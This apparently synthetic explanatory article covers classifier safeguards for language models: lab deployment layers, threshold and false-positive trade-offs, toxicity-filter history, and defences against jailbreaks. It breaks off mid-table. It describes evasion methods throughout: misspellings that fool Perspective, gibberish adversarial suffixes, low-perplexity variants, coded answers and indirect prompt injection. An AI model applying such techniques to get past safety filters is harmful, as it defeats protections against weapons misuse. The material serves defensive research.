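# Input and output classifiers as safeguards against misuse of language models

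## What a classifier safeguard is and why it sits outside the model

A classifier safeguard is a program that checks the text going into and coming out of a language model and blocks what the developer has ruled too dangerous. In most systems it is a second, smaller language model. It can also be a small detector that reads the main model's activations, the internal numbers the network computes as it produces each word. The classifier scores how likely a text is to be harmful, and the surrounding software acts on that score. Anthropic, which develops Claude, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, use such classifiers to keep their models from helping people build chemical or biological weapons or break into well-defended computer systems.

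Both companies also train their models to refuse such requests, but users found ways around the refusals. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to prevent. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), many effective jailbreaks were already public and worked on most models without classifiers.

### One request, stage by stage

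If someone asks a chatbot about growing a virus in the laboratory, the topic alone is weak evidence of misuse. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Companies arrange their checks differently, but they usually follow the order in Anthropic's overview of its planned layers: access controls, then real-time classifiers, then slower monitoring.

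The account check happens before any person or system reads the question, so it relies only on the user's identity and record. It can set how strict the later stages will be. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post on the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, describes a more conservative refusal boundary for accounts the company rates as higher risk. Vetting can also loosen the rules. Anthropic's staff review some organisations by hand and, where their business requires it, give them a model whose output the real-time classifiers do not restrict.

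The input classifier scores the prompt before the main model responds. If the score is too high, the system can refuse or send the request to a less capable model, called a fallback. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, works this way. Input classifiers are limited because many prompts are ambiguous until the answer exists. They are especially useful against prompts that try to disguise the answer in advance. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) trained its input classifier to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, because a filter that hadn't seen the prompt couldn't interpret a coded answer.

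The main model then receives the whole conversation and can refuse, answer in part or answer in full. Refusal training is itself a safeguard, and it has improved. OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks with the other safeguards switched off, and the model refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favors Astra, because OpenAI generated the prompts by attacking earlier models.

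The output classifier scores the response. In the strict form of the design, it does not receive the prompt, so it never sees the prompt wording that misled the main model. It can score a response while the main model is still writing and cut it off partway. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more elaborate arrangement. In higher-risk uses, detectors on Astra's activations can pause the text being sent to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. If it is not, the text resumes. A fast classifier also checks every conversation for content about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. It passes any such content to a slower "safety reasoner", a language model that OpenAI trained to classify responses using a taxonomy of threats and block those in high-risk categories.

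Log review comes last, after the user has received the answer, but it can draw on many conversations from one account. Anthropic notes that monitoring classifiers can outperform real-time ones because nobody is waiting for the result. At OpenAI, an account that crosses a risk threshold may go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a person, with consequences ranging from closer monitoring to a ban. Log review requires stored conversations, and some customers have contracts that prohibit storage. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic began retaining all its traffic for 30 days, overriding earlier zero-retention agreements, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic has since partly relaxed this policy. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* offers eligible customers zero retention until the company finishes a system that keeps the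 data in storage the customer controls.

### Reasons for a separate filter

The most practical reason to put this effort into a classifier rather than the main model's refusals is speed. Changing the main model's weights (the numbers learned in training) may change anything else the model does, so the developer has to test all of it again. A classifier has only one job to test. Anthropic found that it could train a new one in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in an hour or two, though putting it into production sometimes took days. The company needed this speed in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. By the end of the month it had trained a classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests.

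A separate filter can also block one subject without affecting the model's other uses. The first filters that Anthropic switched on for its riskier models in 2025 covered what *Activating ASL3 protections* calls "a narrow class" of information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic applied the same approach more crudely to Fable 5, blocking almost all biology queries at launch. This let everyone else use the model while the company worked on a finer filter. In August it retrained the biology classifier, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its own tests.

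Third, outsiders can audit what a classifier is meant to do. Developers can write a document, which Anthropic calls a constitution, describing what the classifier should allow and block, and then generate the training data from it. An outside expert can read the document and object to a specific line, as Anthropic invited experts to do before the August change. Developers still need to test whether the trained network does what the document describes.

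A separate classifier also avoids a conflict in the main model's training. Developers train the main model both to do what users ask and to refuse some requests, and jailbreaks exploit the tension between these goals. A classifier isn't trained to be helpful and produces only a score, so a story that gets the main model to answer won't necessarily change its score. For a related reason, OpenAI keeps its biology refusal training separate from its classifier training, to make it less likely that both fail on the same prompt. The separation appears to help. On a sample of prompts from their testing programme, Sharma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against refusal training alone and 0.5% of the time with an input and an output classifier added. But a classifier made from a language model keeps some of a language model's weaknesses, and Anthropic accepts that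 users can sometimes trick such a classifier.

### Reasons against

Every classifier uses computing power on every request, though nearly all requests are harmless. The improved system of Sharma and colleagues increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. Later designs aim to reduce this overhead. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) runs a more demanding check only on exchanges that a lighter one has flagged.

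Because of the pressure to save money, the filter tends to be worse at understanding text than the model it guards. Sharma and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the same paper, they trained classifiers of five sizes and found that robustness rose consistently with size. If the main model can make sense of a disguised request and the classifier cannot, the request may get through. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) reports trials of two off-the-shelf filters, OpenAI's moderation service and the freely available model Llama Guard 3. Both improved on refusal training alone, but an automated attack still succeeded more than half the time. Those are general-purpose filters, so the result is weak evidence about one that a developer has built for a single narrow subject. The paper also criticizes yes-or-no filtering for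 turning doubtful cases into refusals, and proposes using a classifier to trigger closer scrutiny instead, which is roughly what OpenAI's pause-and-check arrangement does.

Tuning can't address the last objection, which is that a classifier protects a service, and anyone who holds the main model's weights can run the model without it. Refusal training, by contrast, remains in the weights when they are copied. If a developer publishes the weights, whoever downloads them decides whether to install a classifier. Otherwise, the safeguard depends on the weights staying secret. Anthropic therefore lists weight theft among the ways someone might obtain an unguarded Claude, and uses security controls to guard against it.

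### Counting the errors

The developer turns a classifier's score into a decision by choosing a threshold, the score above which the system blocks a text or escalates it. At a given threshold, the true positive rate is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. A flagged harmless text is called a false positive, or a false refusal if the user ends up without an answer. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that obtain the harmful content sought. It usually describes the whole guarded system rather than the classifier alone, and it depends on the attackers' effort and skill.

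A filter's true and false positive rates can both look excellent while most of its alarms are false, because harmful requests are so rare. If 100 of 10 million exchanges are harmful, a filter with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05% catches 95 of them. It also flags about 5,000 harmless exchanges, so only about one alarm in 54 is real. These figures are illustrative, and nobody outside the companies can easily check the true number of harmful requests, but any realistic number will be a very small fraction of the traffic.

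Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row below shows the filter just described, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates for the same classifier at different thresholds.

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmful exchanges missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.01% | 80 | 20 | about 1,000 |
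| Middle | 95% | 0.05% | 95 | 5 | about 5,000 |
| Low | 99% | 0.5% | 99 | 1 | about 50,000 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds about 270 false alarms for each extra hit. Lowering it from middle to low adds more than 11,000 for each extra hit. How much this matters depends on what an alarm triggers. Fifty thousand false alarms might be tolerable if each one only causes a one-second pause or a fallback to a slightly weaker model, but probably not if each one causes an outright refusal or sends a case to a human reviewer.

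Sharma and colleagues first set ceilings on false positives (on one set of ordinary multi-turn conversations, an increase of no more than 0.5 percentage points) and then searched for the pair of input and output thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks under those ceilings. Their earlier prototype, which they had tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. The improved system, which covered a different set of topics, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. That increase was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it rests on about 19 extra refusals. Over 10 million conversations, the same rate would mean about 38,000. The researchers found the increase more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

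For Fable 5, Anthropic set the classifiers to block a band of requests that it knew were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would pass. It calls this band the safety margin. The margin also limits the damage when someone gets only slightly past the filter, because the requests they can reach were never very dangerous.

Changing a classifier's threshold trades one kind of error for the other: blocking harmless requests or missing harmful ones. To reduce both at once, a developer needs a better classifier. Anthropic claims this for its August biology update, which it says separates harmless from doubtful questions more finely. A developer can also change what counts as harmful. Anthropic says its newest cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests than before, and attributes part of the drop to a decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not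 write exploits for them.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra's guarded configuration on requests it thought a model should refuse and on others it thought were harmless. Astra refused 82.9% of the first set, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed 95.3% of the harmless set, down from 99%. A lower filter threshold would produce this pattern, because the filters would catch more harmful requests and wrongly block more harmless ones. But the model's own refusals had also changed, and SecureBio counted them together with the filters' blocks, so the results don't separate the effect of the filters from that of the model.

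### Why universal jailbreaks are the target

A true positive rate of 95% gives less protection when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would pass 50% on the fourteenth attempt. Real attempts are not independent, and log reviewers could notice thirteen blocked prompts in a row. Still, developers do not expect to stop every harmful answer, and they have had to decide which successful attacks matter most.

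Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice would gain significantly from a model's help with chemical or biological weapons only if its answers were reliable, detailed and specific, and covered the vast majority of the questions that came up. Reliability matters because a novice cannot tell a correct protocol from a wrong one. In Anthropic's threat model, the novice makes dozens of queries over weeks to months. A single answer that gets past the filter does not meet these conditions, but a universal jailbreak does, because it is one prompting strategy that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful queries in a domain. It in effect gives the attacker a model with no safeguards.

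Universal jailbreaks matter because they can help an attacker through every step of a long project. Sharma and colleagues modelled a weapons project as a chain of steps and, based on their most successful tester, gave the attacker a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. If the project needs detailed answers at all of ten steps, the chance of getting them is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. For twenty steps, it is about one in 27,000. Sharma and colleagues offer the model as an illustration and state that it treats the steps as independent and equally hard. A universal jailbreak breaks the independence assumption, because an attacker who has one for the first step very likely has it for the twentieth, which makes the length of the chain much less of an obstacle.

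OpenAI reasons similarly about biology. It worries less about a single response getting past one layer because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting. Neither company has shown that attackers need this sustained help, and it is hard to see how anyone could test that directly. The main way the assumption might fail, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that a novice could get a good plan from the model quickly and carry it out over months without further help. Anthropic provisionally left such cases out of its primary analysis and says its protection against them is lower.

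The reasoning fits cybersecurity less well. A user can split an attack into steps that are each permissible and spread them over several sessions or accounts without a universal jailbreak, and one working exploit may be enough to do damage. OpenAI prioritizes broadly reusable attacks in this field too, but it also tracks narrow failures that would enable an important step towards severe harm.

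## From comment moderation to filters on generated text, 2017 to 2022

Classifier safeguards grew out of comment moderation. In February 2017, Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective, a service that scores how "toxic" a piece of text is. A news site could send it a reader's comment and get back a score from 0 to 100 in real time. The New York Times planned to run all its comments through Perspective so that human moderators could start with the flagged ones. By 2021, Jigsaw was processing about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop, a technology news site.

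### Perspective and its errors

Jigsaw counted a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it would probably make someone leave a discussion. To train the model, Google and Jigsaw gathered millions of comments from publishers and asked panels of ten people to rate them on a scale from very toxic to very healthy. The raters saw the text of each comment but no information about its author.

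Jigsaw is closing Perspective. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, cites advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone product, and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Researchers had also come to use Perspective as a measuring instrument, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses what the closure means for evaluating language models.

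In the month of the service's launch, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took nine insulting phrases from Jigsaw's own demonstration site and slightly altered the spelling or punctuation of the offensive words. The phrases' scores fell from between 79% and 91% to 20% or less, although a person could still read them easily. The researchers saw only the scores on the site and had no access to the model or its training data, so anyone could have done the same. When they negated the insults, for example by saying that someone was not stupid, the scores stayed between 65% and 84%. Both errors suggest that the model relied heavily on individual words.

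Evading Perspective took no technical skill, though nine hand-picked phrases can't show how often it failed in ordinary use. Hosseini and colleagues doubted that training on misspelled examples could cover every variant, and thought a spell-checker might cause more false alarms. They also suggested temporarily blocking users who repeatedly trigger the filter, an early version of the account-level enforcement that OpenAI now uses. Perspective's developers later updated the model, but Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, still found serious gaps when they tested it on a new set of toxic phrases.

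Other errors came from the training data. Early versions of Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments that mentioned a race, religion or gender. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) explains that raters had judged most of the training comments with these words to be toxic, often correctly, so the model learned to associate the words themselves with toxicity.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found a similar problem with dialect. They studied two collections of tweets often used to train hate-speech detectors, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. They estimated from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be in African American English (AAE). In the smaller collection, this likelihood had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". They then trained a classifier on each collection. The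 one trained on the smaller collection marked 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English. The one trained on the larger collection wrongly marked 26.0% of AAE tweets and 4.5% of white-aligned tweets as abusive.

The first classifier's overall accuracy did not reveal the problem, since it was higher on African American English (AAE) tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%). Presumably, so many AAE tweets in the collection were labeled "offensive" that predicting that label was usually correct.

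Sap and colleagues tested whether the labels could be improved. They asked crowd workers to rate 1,351 tweets and prompted some to consider the author's dialect or likely race. The workers rated whether each tweet could offend anyone, from 0 for "no" to 1 for "yes", and either prompt lowered the average for tweets in African American English from 0.55 to 0.44. Three-quarters of the workers were white, so the size of the effect might differ in another group. Still, the result suggests that developers can reduce this bias before training a classifier by changing the instructions they give raters.

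### Judging what a model writes

By 2020, researchers were also using Perspective to score text written by language models. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman et al., 2020) collected 100,000 sentence openings from web pages and had five models continue each one 25 times. Perspective rated at least one of GPT-3's 25 continuations as probably toxic for 50% of the harmless openings and 87% of the toxic ones.

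The researchers then tried to make the smaller GPT-2 less toxic. Banning a list of swearwords reduced its toxicity rate on harmless openings only from 48% to 43%. Further training on non-toxic text reduced it to 23%. Using a classifier to steer each word as the model wrote reduced it to 17%, but each continuation took 14 seconds instead of 0.2. The researchers therefore sampled only 10 continuations per opening with this method, which gave it fewer chances to produce toxic text.

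The researchers used Perspective here to measure toxicity, and it was less reliable on machine text than on human text. When they judged 100 samples of each themselves, they agreed with it on 88% of the web documents but only 80% of the GPT-2 samples. Model developers adopted the test anyway. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google language model, used the same openings, also scored the output with Perspective, and warned that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem for an application.

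*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020), from Facebook AI Research, described a chatbot that used a classifier to check both the user's message and its own draft reply. If the classifier flagged either, the chatbot changed the subject to one of about 1,100 harmless topics. Earlier classifiers had learned from what people wrote to each other. Xu and colleagues instead paid crowd workers to provoke chatbots into saying something offensive. They collected 5,784 conversations this way, held some back for testing, and trained a new classifier on the others.

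They tested the system on 180 held-back conversations and asked people to judge the replies:

| System | Replies judged acceptable |
|---|---|
| Chatbot with no filter | 55.0% |
| With an earlier published classifier | 78.2% |
| With a new classifier, without the provoked conversations | 87.2% |
| With a classifier also trained on the provoked conversations | 94.4% |
| With a further classifier for sensitive topics | 96.6% |

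The filter trained on provoked conversations had little effect on ordinary chat. It changed the subject in 0.3% of replies, and people who compared whole conversations had no significant preference for the unfiltered chatbot. The last step in the table produced only about four more acceptable replies out of 180, and it raised the rate of subject changes to 4.8%.

The crowd workers had produced the 180 test conversations by provoking six other versions of the chatbot, so nobody had specifically tried to beat the best filter. An attack designed against that filter, known as an adaptive attack, would probably have succeeded more often.

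Xu and colleagues also trained the chatbot itself to change the subject. Anyone who downloaded this version would have no separate filter to remove, but it gave acceptable replies 78.3% of the time at best. They advised against grading a filtered chatbot with a classifier, because a chatbot graded by its own filter will look perfect.

### OpenAI's moderation model

A single toxicity score was too crude for a company with many kinds of customer. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the model behind a moderation service that OpenAI offered to developers. The model's taxonomy had five main categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. The model scored these separately, along with three severe subcategories: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic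 violence. The taxonomy also described acceptable content that resembled undesired content, such as sex education or hate speech quoted for commentary.

Most of the work went into finding examples. In a sample of user prompts, only 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats, so labelling random prompts would have turned up few of either. OpenAI therefore used active learning, in which the current model's scores help determine what people label next. The company scored a large random sample of its traffic and sent people a mix of randomly chosen text, text with high scores, and text with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. It then retrained the model on the labelled text and repeated the process.

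In an experiment with three rounds of active learning, about 40% of the texts chosen by this method belonged to at least one unwanted category, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. The share containing hateful threats rose 22-fold, but only to 0.67%.

Where real examples were too scarce, OpenAI had GPT-3 write them. Some formed a first training set for categories with almost no public data. Others were modelled on real cases and, once people had checked them, were used to fill out rare subcategories. A third set addressed the bias towards identity terms. OpenAI filled in the subject of insulting sentences with either a group of people or an object, to teach the model that neither a group's name nor a negative adjective is hateful by itself. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples of this kind raised the area under the model's precision-recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.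 This measure summarizes performance across all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. Adding a large amount of unchecked synthetic text made the model worse.

Real traffic helped most in the rarest categories. On self-harm, a model trained on public data scored 0.063, and adding the synthetic examples raised the score only to 0.086. With 60,000 labelled samples from OpenAI's own traffic, it reached 0.621. A developer with few users could not easily have repeated this result.

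Markov and colleagues also compared their model with Perspective. Each did better on data labelled according to its own definitions, so those results are weak evidence of which was the better classifier. On two outside collections of hateful posts, OpenAI's model scored somewhat higher (0.65 to 0.60 on tweets and 0.91 to 0.88 on forum posts). Like earlier classifiers, it handled typos and deliberate misspellings poorly, and the word "gay" could raise its hate score. Only about 5% of its training samples were in languages other than English.

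OpenAI has since replaced this model with omni-moderation-latest, which accepts images as well as text and covers more categories. *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024) tested the new model. OpenAI still documented the service when *CoPE* (2025), a paper on a small content-labelling model, cited it. The service remains a general-purpose tool for developers, unlike the specialist biology and cybersecurity filters on GPT-6 Astra. From late 2023, developers could also download open guard models and run similar checks themselves.

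### A filter that should almost never fail

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, asked whether a filter could be made reliable enough to use safely where one mistake might be catastrophic. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) studied this question with a harmless task, in which injuries to fictional characters stood in for catastrophes. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and the filter had to reject any continuation in which a character got hurt.

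The researchers set an extremely low threshold, rejecting anything with a score above roughly 0.2%. Of about 100,000 ordinary story excerpts, 2,447 contained an injury. The final filter missed two of these and rejected about a quarter of the harmless excerpts. Readers hardly noticed the rejections, because the model wrote a new sentence each time. People who compared filtered stories with unfiltered ones preferred the filtered version 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

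This trade-off is much better than most chatbots can get. A story can continue in many acceptable ways, but a student with a chemistry question wants the answer to that question, and if the filter rejects every correct answer, generating more answers won't help. Ziegler and colleagues say that further work would have to test whether such strict thresholds are practical on open-ended tasks.

They then tried to make the filter harder to fool through adversarial training, which means finding inputs that defeat a model and training it on them. Contractors wrote injuries that the filter missed, GPT-3 paraphrased them, and finally the contractors used a tool that suggested which words to change. The researchers retrained the filter after each round. They measured how long a contractor needed, on average, to find a new failure:

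| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Attackers needed about twice as long but still succeeded in under an hour. The injuries that contractors later got past the filter tended to be milder or more ambiguous, but the researchers still got explicit ones past it when they attacked it themselves. The times may somewhat understate how hard the filter was to fool. When collecting attacks for training, the researchers counted an injury as missed if its score fell below 5%, a much easier target than 0.2%, and they probably used the same cutoff when timing the contractors.

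This improvement did not show up on the ordinary test, where the filter missed two injuries out of 2,447 both before and after adversarial training. With so few misses, the true miss rate could be between about 0.01% and 0.3%, and narrowing that range would take far more labelled examples. Even a precise rate for ordinary stories would not show how often the filter misses injuries in stories written by a determined attacker.

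### When users could steer the writer

Later developers kept the basic form of these systems: written categories, a score for each, and a threshold that suits the use. OpenAI defined acceptable content next to some of its forbidden categories, and Anthropic later did the same in its constitutions. Later filters also inherited known problems, including disguised spelling, false alarms on sensitive but harmless subjects, and weaker coverage of languages other than English.

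Unlike comment moderators, developers of language models control the source of the text they filter. They can discard a draft before anyone reads it, generate another, or retrain the model.

But users also gained some control over the model that writes the text. Someone who disguises an insult in a comment has to keep it readable to its target, which limits the disguise. A chatbot user can ask for an answer in any form that the model can write and the user can decode, even if nobody else can understand it. More capable models can follow more elaborate instructions of this kind.

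The harm also became harder to recognize. Crowd workers can judge whether a remark is rude, and Ziegler and colleagues chose injuries as the harm to detect partly because people without special training could spot them. Instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen may contain no offensive words, and most people could not tell whether the instructions would work.

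## Screening prompts for jailbreaks, 2023 to 2025

Until mid-2023, most people who wrote jailbreaks did so by hand, trying one wording after another. That July, Andy Zou and colleagues published a program that finds them automatically. It adds a short string of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads) to a harmful request and keeps changing the string until the model answers. The strings usually look like gibberish, and some that worked on freely downloadable models also worked on ChatGPT. Within months, other researchers had proposed several defences that needed little computation, most of which relied on some unusual feature of these strings.

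### Perplexity filters

A language model finds gibberish hard to predict, and perplexity measures how hard. For a text of n tokens, w₁ to wₙ, *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) gives the standard formula:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it, and the sum runs over all n tokens. If every token had a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity would be 100. A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold.

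Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set the threshold for their perplexity filter at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. The filter therefore let every plain harmful request through and left the main model to refuse it. When attack strings were added to the requests, the filter caught practically all of them on five models. It also flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions, and a stricter version that checked ten tokens at a time flagged about 9%. Code, web addresses and mathematics are especially likely to cause false alarms because they are hard to predict even when harmless.

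Jain and colleagues then changed the attack to also look for strings with low perplexity. The new strings almost always passed the basic filter, but only about 20% passed the stricter one. When they put more weight on fluency, the attack worked no better than asking the harmful question on its own. Shorter strings passed the stricter filter somewhat more often, at 32% for strings of ten tokens.

Perplexity filters usually miss jailbreaks that a person or another language model has written as a story or a plausible set of instructions. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, and a harmful request in good English is quite predictable. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with a harmless sentence. GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of about 137. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning and raises the perplexity to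 237, but misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises it to 1,045.

Tests of prompt injection on Google's Gemini models showed the same weakness. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads on someone else's behalf, such as an email. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against one that produced readable text.

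### Rewriting the prompt

Jain and colleagues also tried to break the attack strings without detecting them. They had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the main model saw it, hoping that the paraphrase would keep the request and lose the gibberish. They tested this on three open chatbots:

| Model | Attack success without paraphrasing | With paraphrasing | Same requests with no attack string |
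|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all the benefit of the attack for Vicuna and Guanaco, but did little for Alpaca, which answered most harmful requests even without the attack. The defense therefore depends on the main model's refusals, which a fluent jailbreak may get around even after rewording. Paraphrasing also made answers to ordinary instructions worse, by roughly 10% overall and 15% for Guanaco. Sometimes ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, answered the prompt instead, and the chatbot then thanked the user for the information.

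An attacker who knows about the paraphraser can attack it too. With full access to a paraphrasing model, the researchers found an input that made it reproduce a ten-token attack string exactly. They expected this to be much harder against a paraphraser the attacker could not inspect.

Retokenising is a milder change that keeps the same text but splits it into smaller tokens, so the model might read "studying" as "study" and "ing". Jain and colleagues chose the splits at random. At their best setting, the attack's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but rose from 70% to 78% on Falcon. Retokenising also made Vicuna slightly more willing to answer harmful requests that had no attack string, perhaps because its refusal training used normally split text.

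### SmoothLLM

Randomly changing a prompt's characters works better as a defence when the defender can do it several times. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that the attack strings usually stopped working if about a tenth of their characters changed. Their defence makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and runs the main model on every copy. A separate check then classifies each response as a successful jailbreak or not. If more than half are successful jailbreaks, SmoothLLM returns one of them, and otherwise it returns one of the other responses.

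If SmoothLLM makes five copies of an attacked prompt with random character changes, and each copy independently has an 80% chance of drawing a refusal, a majority will draw refusals about 94% of the time. Voting is then safer than relying on a single altered copy. But if the attack tolerates the changes well and each copy has only a 40% chance of drawing a refusal, a majority will draw refusals only about 32% of the time. Voting makes the more likely result even more likely, so it helps only against attacks that the changes usually disrupt.

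The original attack strings were very fragile. Without a defence, they succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% with more than six copies, and even two copies reduced the rate on Vicuna to 14%. Robey and colleagues also adapted the attack to SmoothLLM, but it did no better than the ordinary version. The adapted attack still searched for strings of tokens, however, and SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, in which a second language model writes and revises readable prompts. Across four models, it cut PAIR's success rate by 60%, compared with 32% for a perplexity filter.

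Robey and colleagues derived a formula for the probability that SmoothLLM stops an attack. The formula assumes that the attack always fails once a certain number of characters in the string change. This is roughly true of the gibberish strings, but there is little reason to expect it of a readable jailbreak, which a model can often understand despite typos.

The main drawback is that the model has to answer every prompt several times, and Robey and colleagues typically used up to 20 copies. The damage also makes answers to harmless prompts less accurate. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. The researchers avoided most of this loss by having the model answer the original prompt whenever the vote came out safe. A later method, *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic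 Smoothing* (2024), replaces the random damage with rewrites that preserve the prompt's meaning.

### Erase-and-check

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) wanted a defence with a guarantee that would hold against future attacks. Their method, erase-and-check, uses an ordinary filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a chosen limit. If the filter flags any of these versions, erase-and-check blocks the prompt.

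If an attacker adds 15 tokens to the end of a harmful request and erase-and-check removes up to 20, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. A filter that flags the original request will therefore flag the attacked one, whatever the 15 tokens were. This guarantees that erase-and-check catches at least as large a share of attacked requests as the filter catches of the same requests without an attack. That share was 92% when the researchers used Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 test prompts when they trained DistilBERT, a much smaller model, for the job.

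Without this protection, the small filter labelled every harmful prompt as safe when Kumar and colleagues attacked it directly with 20 added tokens.

The certificate covers only attacks that leave the harmful request intact and add no more tokens than the limit. It doesn't cover reworded requests, or requests that the filter would have missed even without the added tokens. Both gaps matter for fluent jailbreaks, which often contain no plainly worded request to recover.

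The number of filter calls also grows quickly if the attacker can put the extra tokens elsewhere. For a 100-token prompt and a limit of five added tokens, the counts are:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Filter calls per prompt |
|---|---|
| At the end | 6 |
| In one block anywhere | about 490 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 79 million |

In the researchers' own tests, which used the small filter, protection against scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds per prompt with a limit of two tokens and 28 seconds with a limit of six. Each extra call to the filter also adds a chance of flagging a harmless prompt by mistake. With a limit of 20 tokens at the end, the Llama 2 version still labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly, but its accuracy fell faster when it checked for blocks anywhere in the prompt. Kumar and colleagues also offered a version without the guarantee, which checked a random 30%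 of the shortened prompts and caught more than 90% of the attacks in under 0.03 seconds each.

### Asking a model to check its own answer

A disguised prompt may still produce an openly harmful answer. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) asked a language model whether each answer was harmful. This output classifier needs no training and can be another copy of the model that wrote the answer.

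One test of self-checking used 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-3.5 caught 98% of its own harmful answers and flagged none of its harmless ones. Llama 2 also caught 98% of its own harmful answers, but it flagged 42% of its harmless ones, including instructions for opening a spreadsheet, when the question asking whether an answer was harmful came before the answer. That fell to 9% when the question came after the answer.

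Phute and colleagues concluded that self-checking reduced attack success to "virtually 0", but their test was small and fairly easy. A 98% detection rate on 50 answers means one miss. They couldn't get Zou and colleagues' automated attack to work, so they used simpler jailbreaks, which targeted the model writing the answer, not the one checking it. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) reports that a similar method still worked on text with attack strings added, where Llama Guard and commercial moderation services failed. It also acknowledges that the self-checking model can be attacked.

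### Retesting with adaptive attacks

By 2025, many researchers had published defences with attack success rates near zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 of these defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated searches that learned from each failed attempt and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

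| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success rate of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
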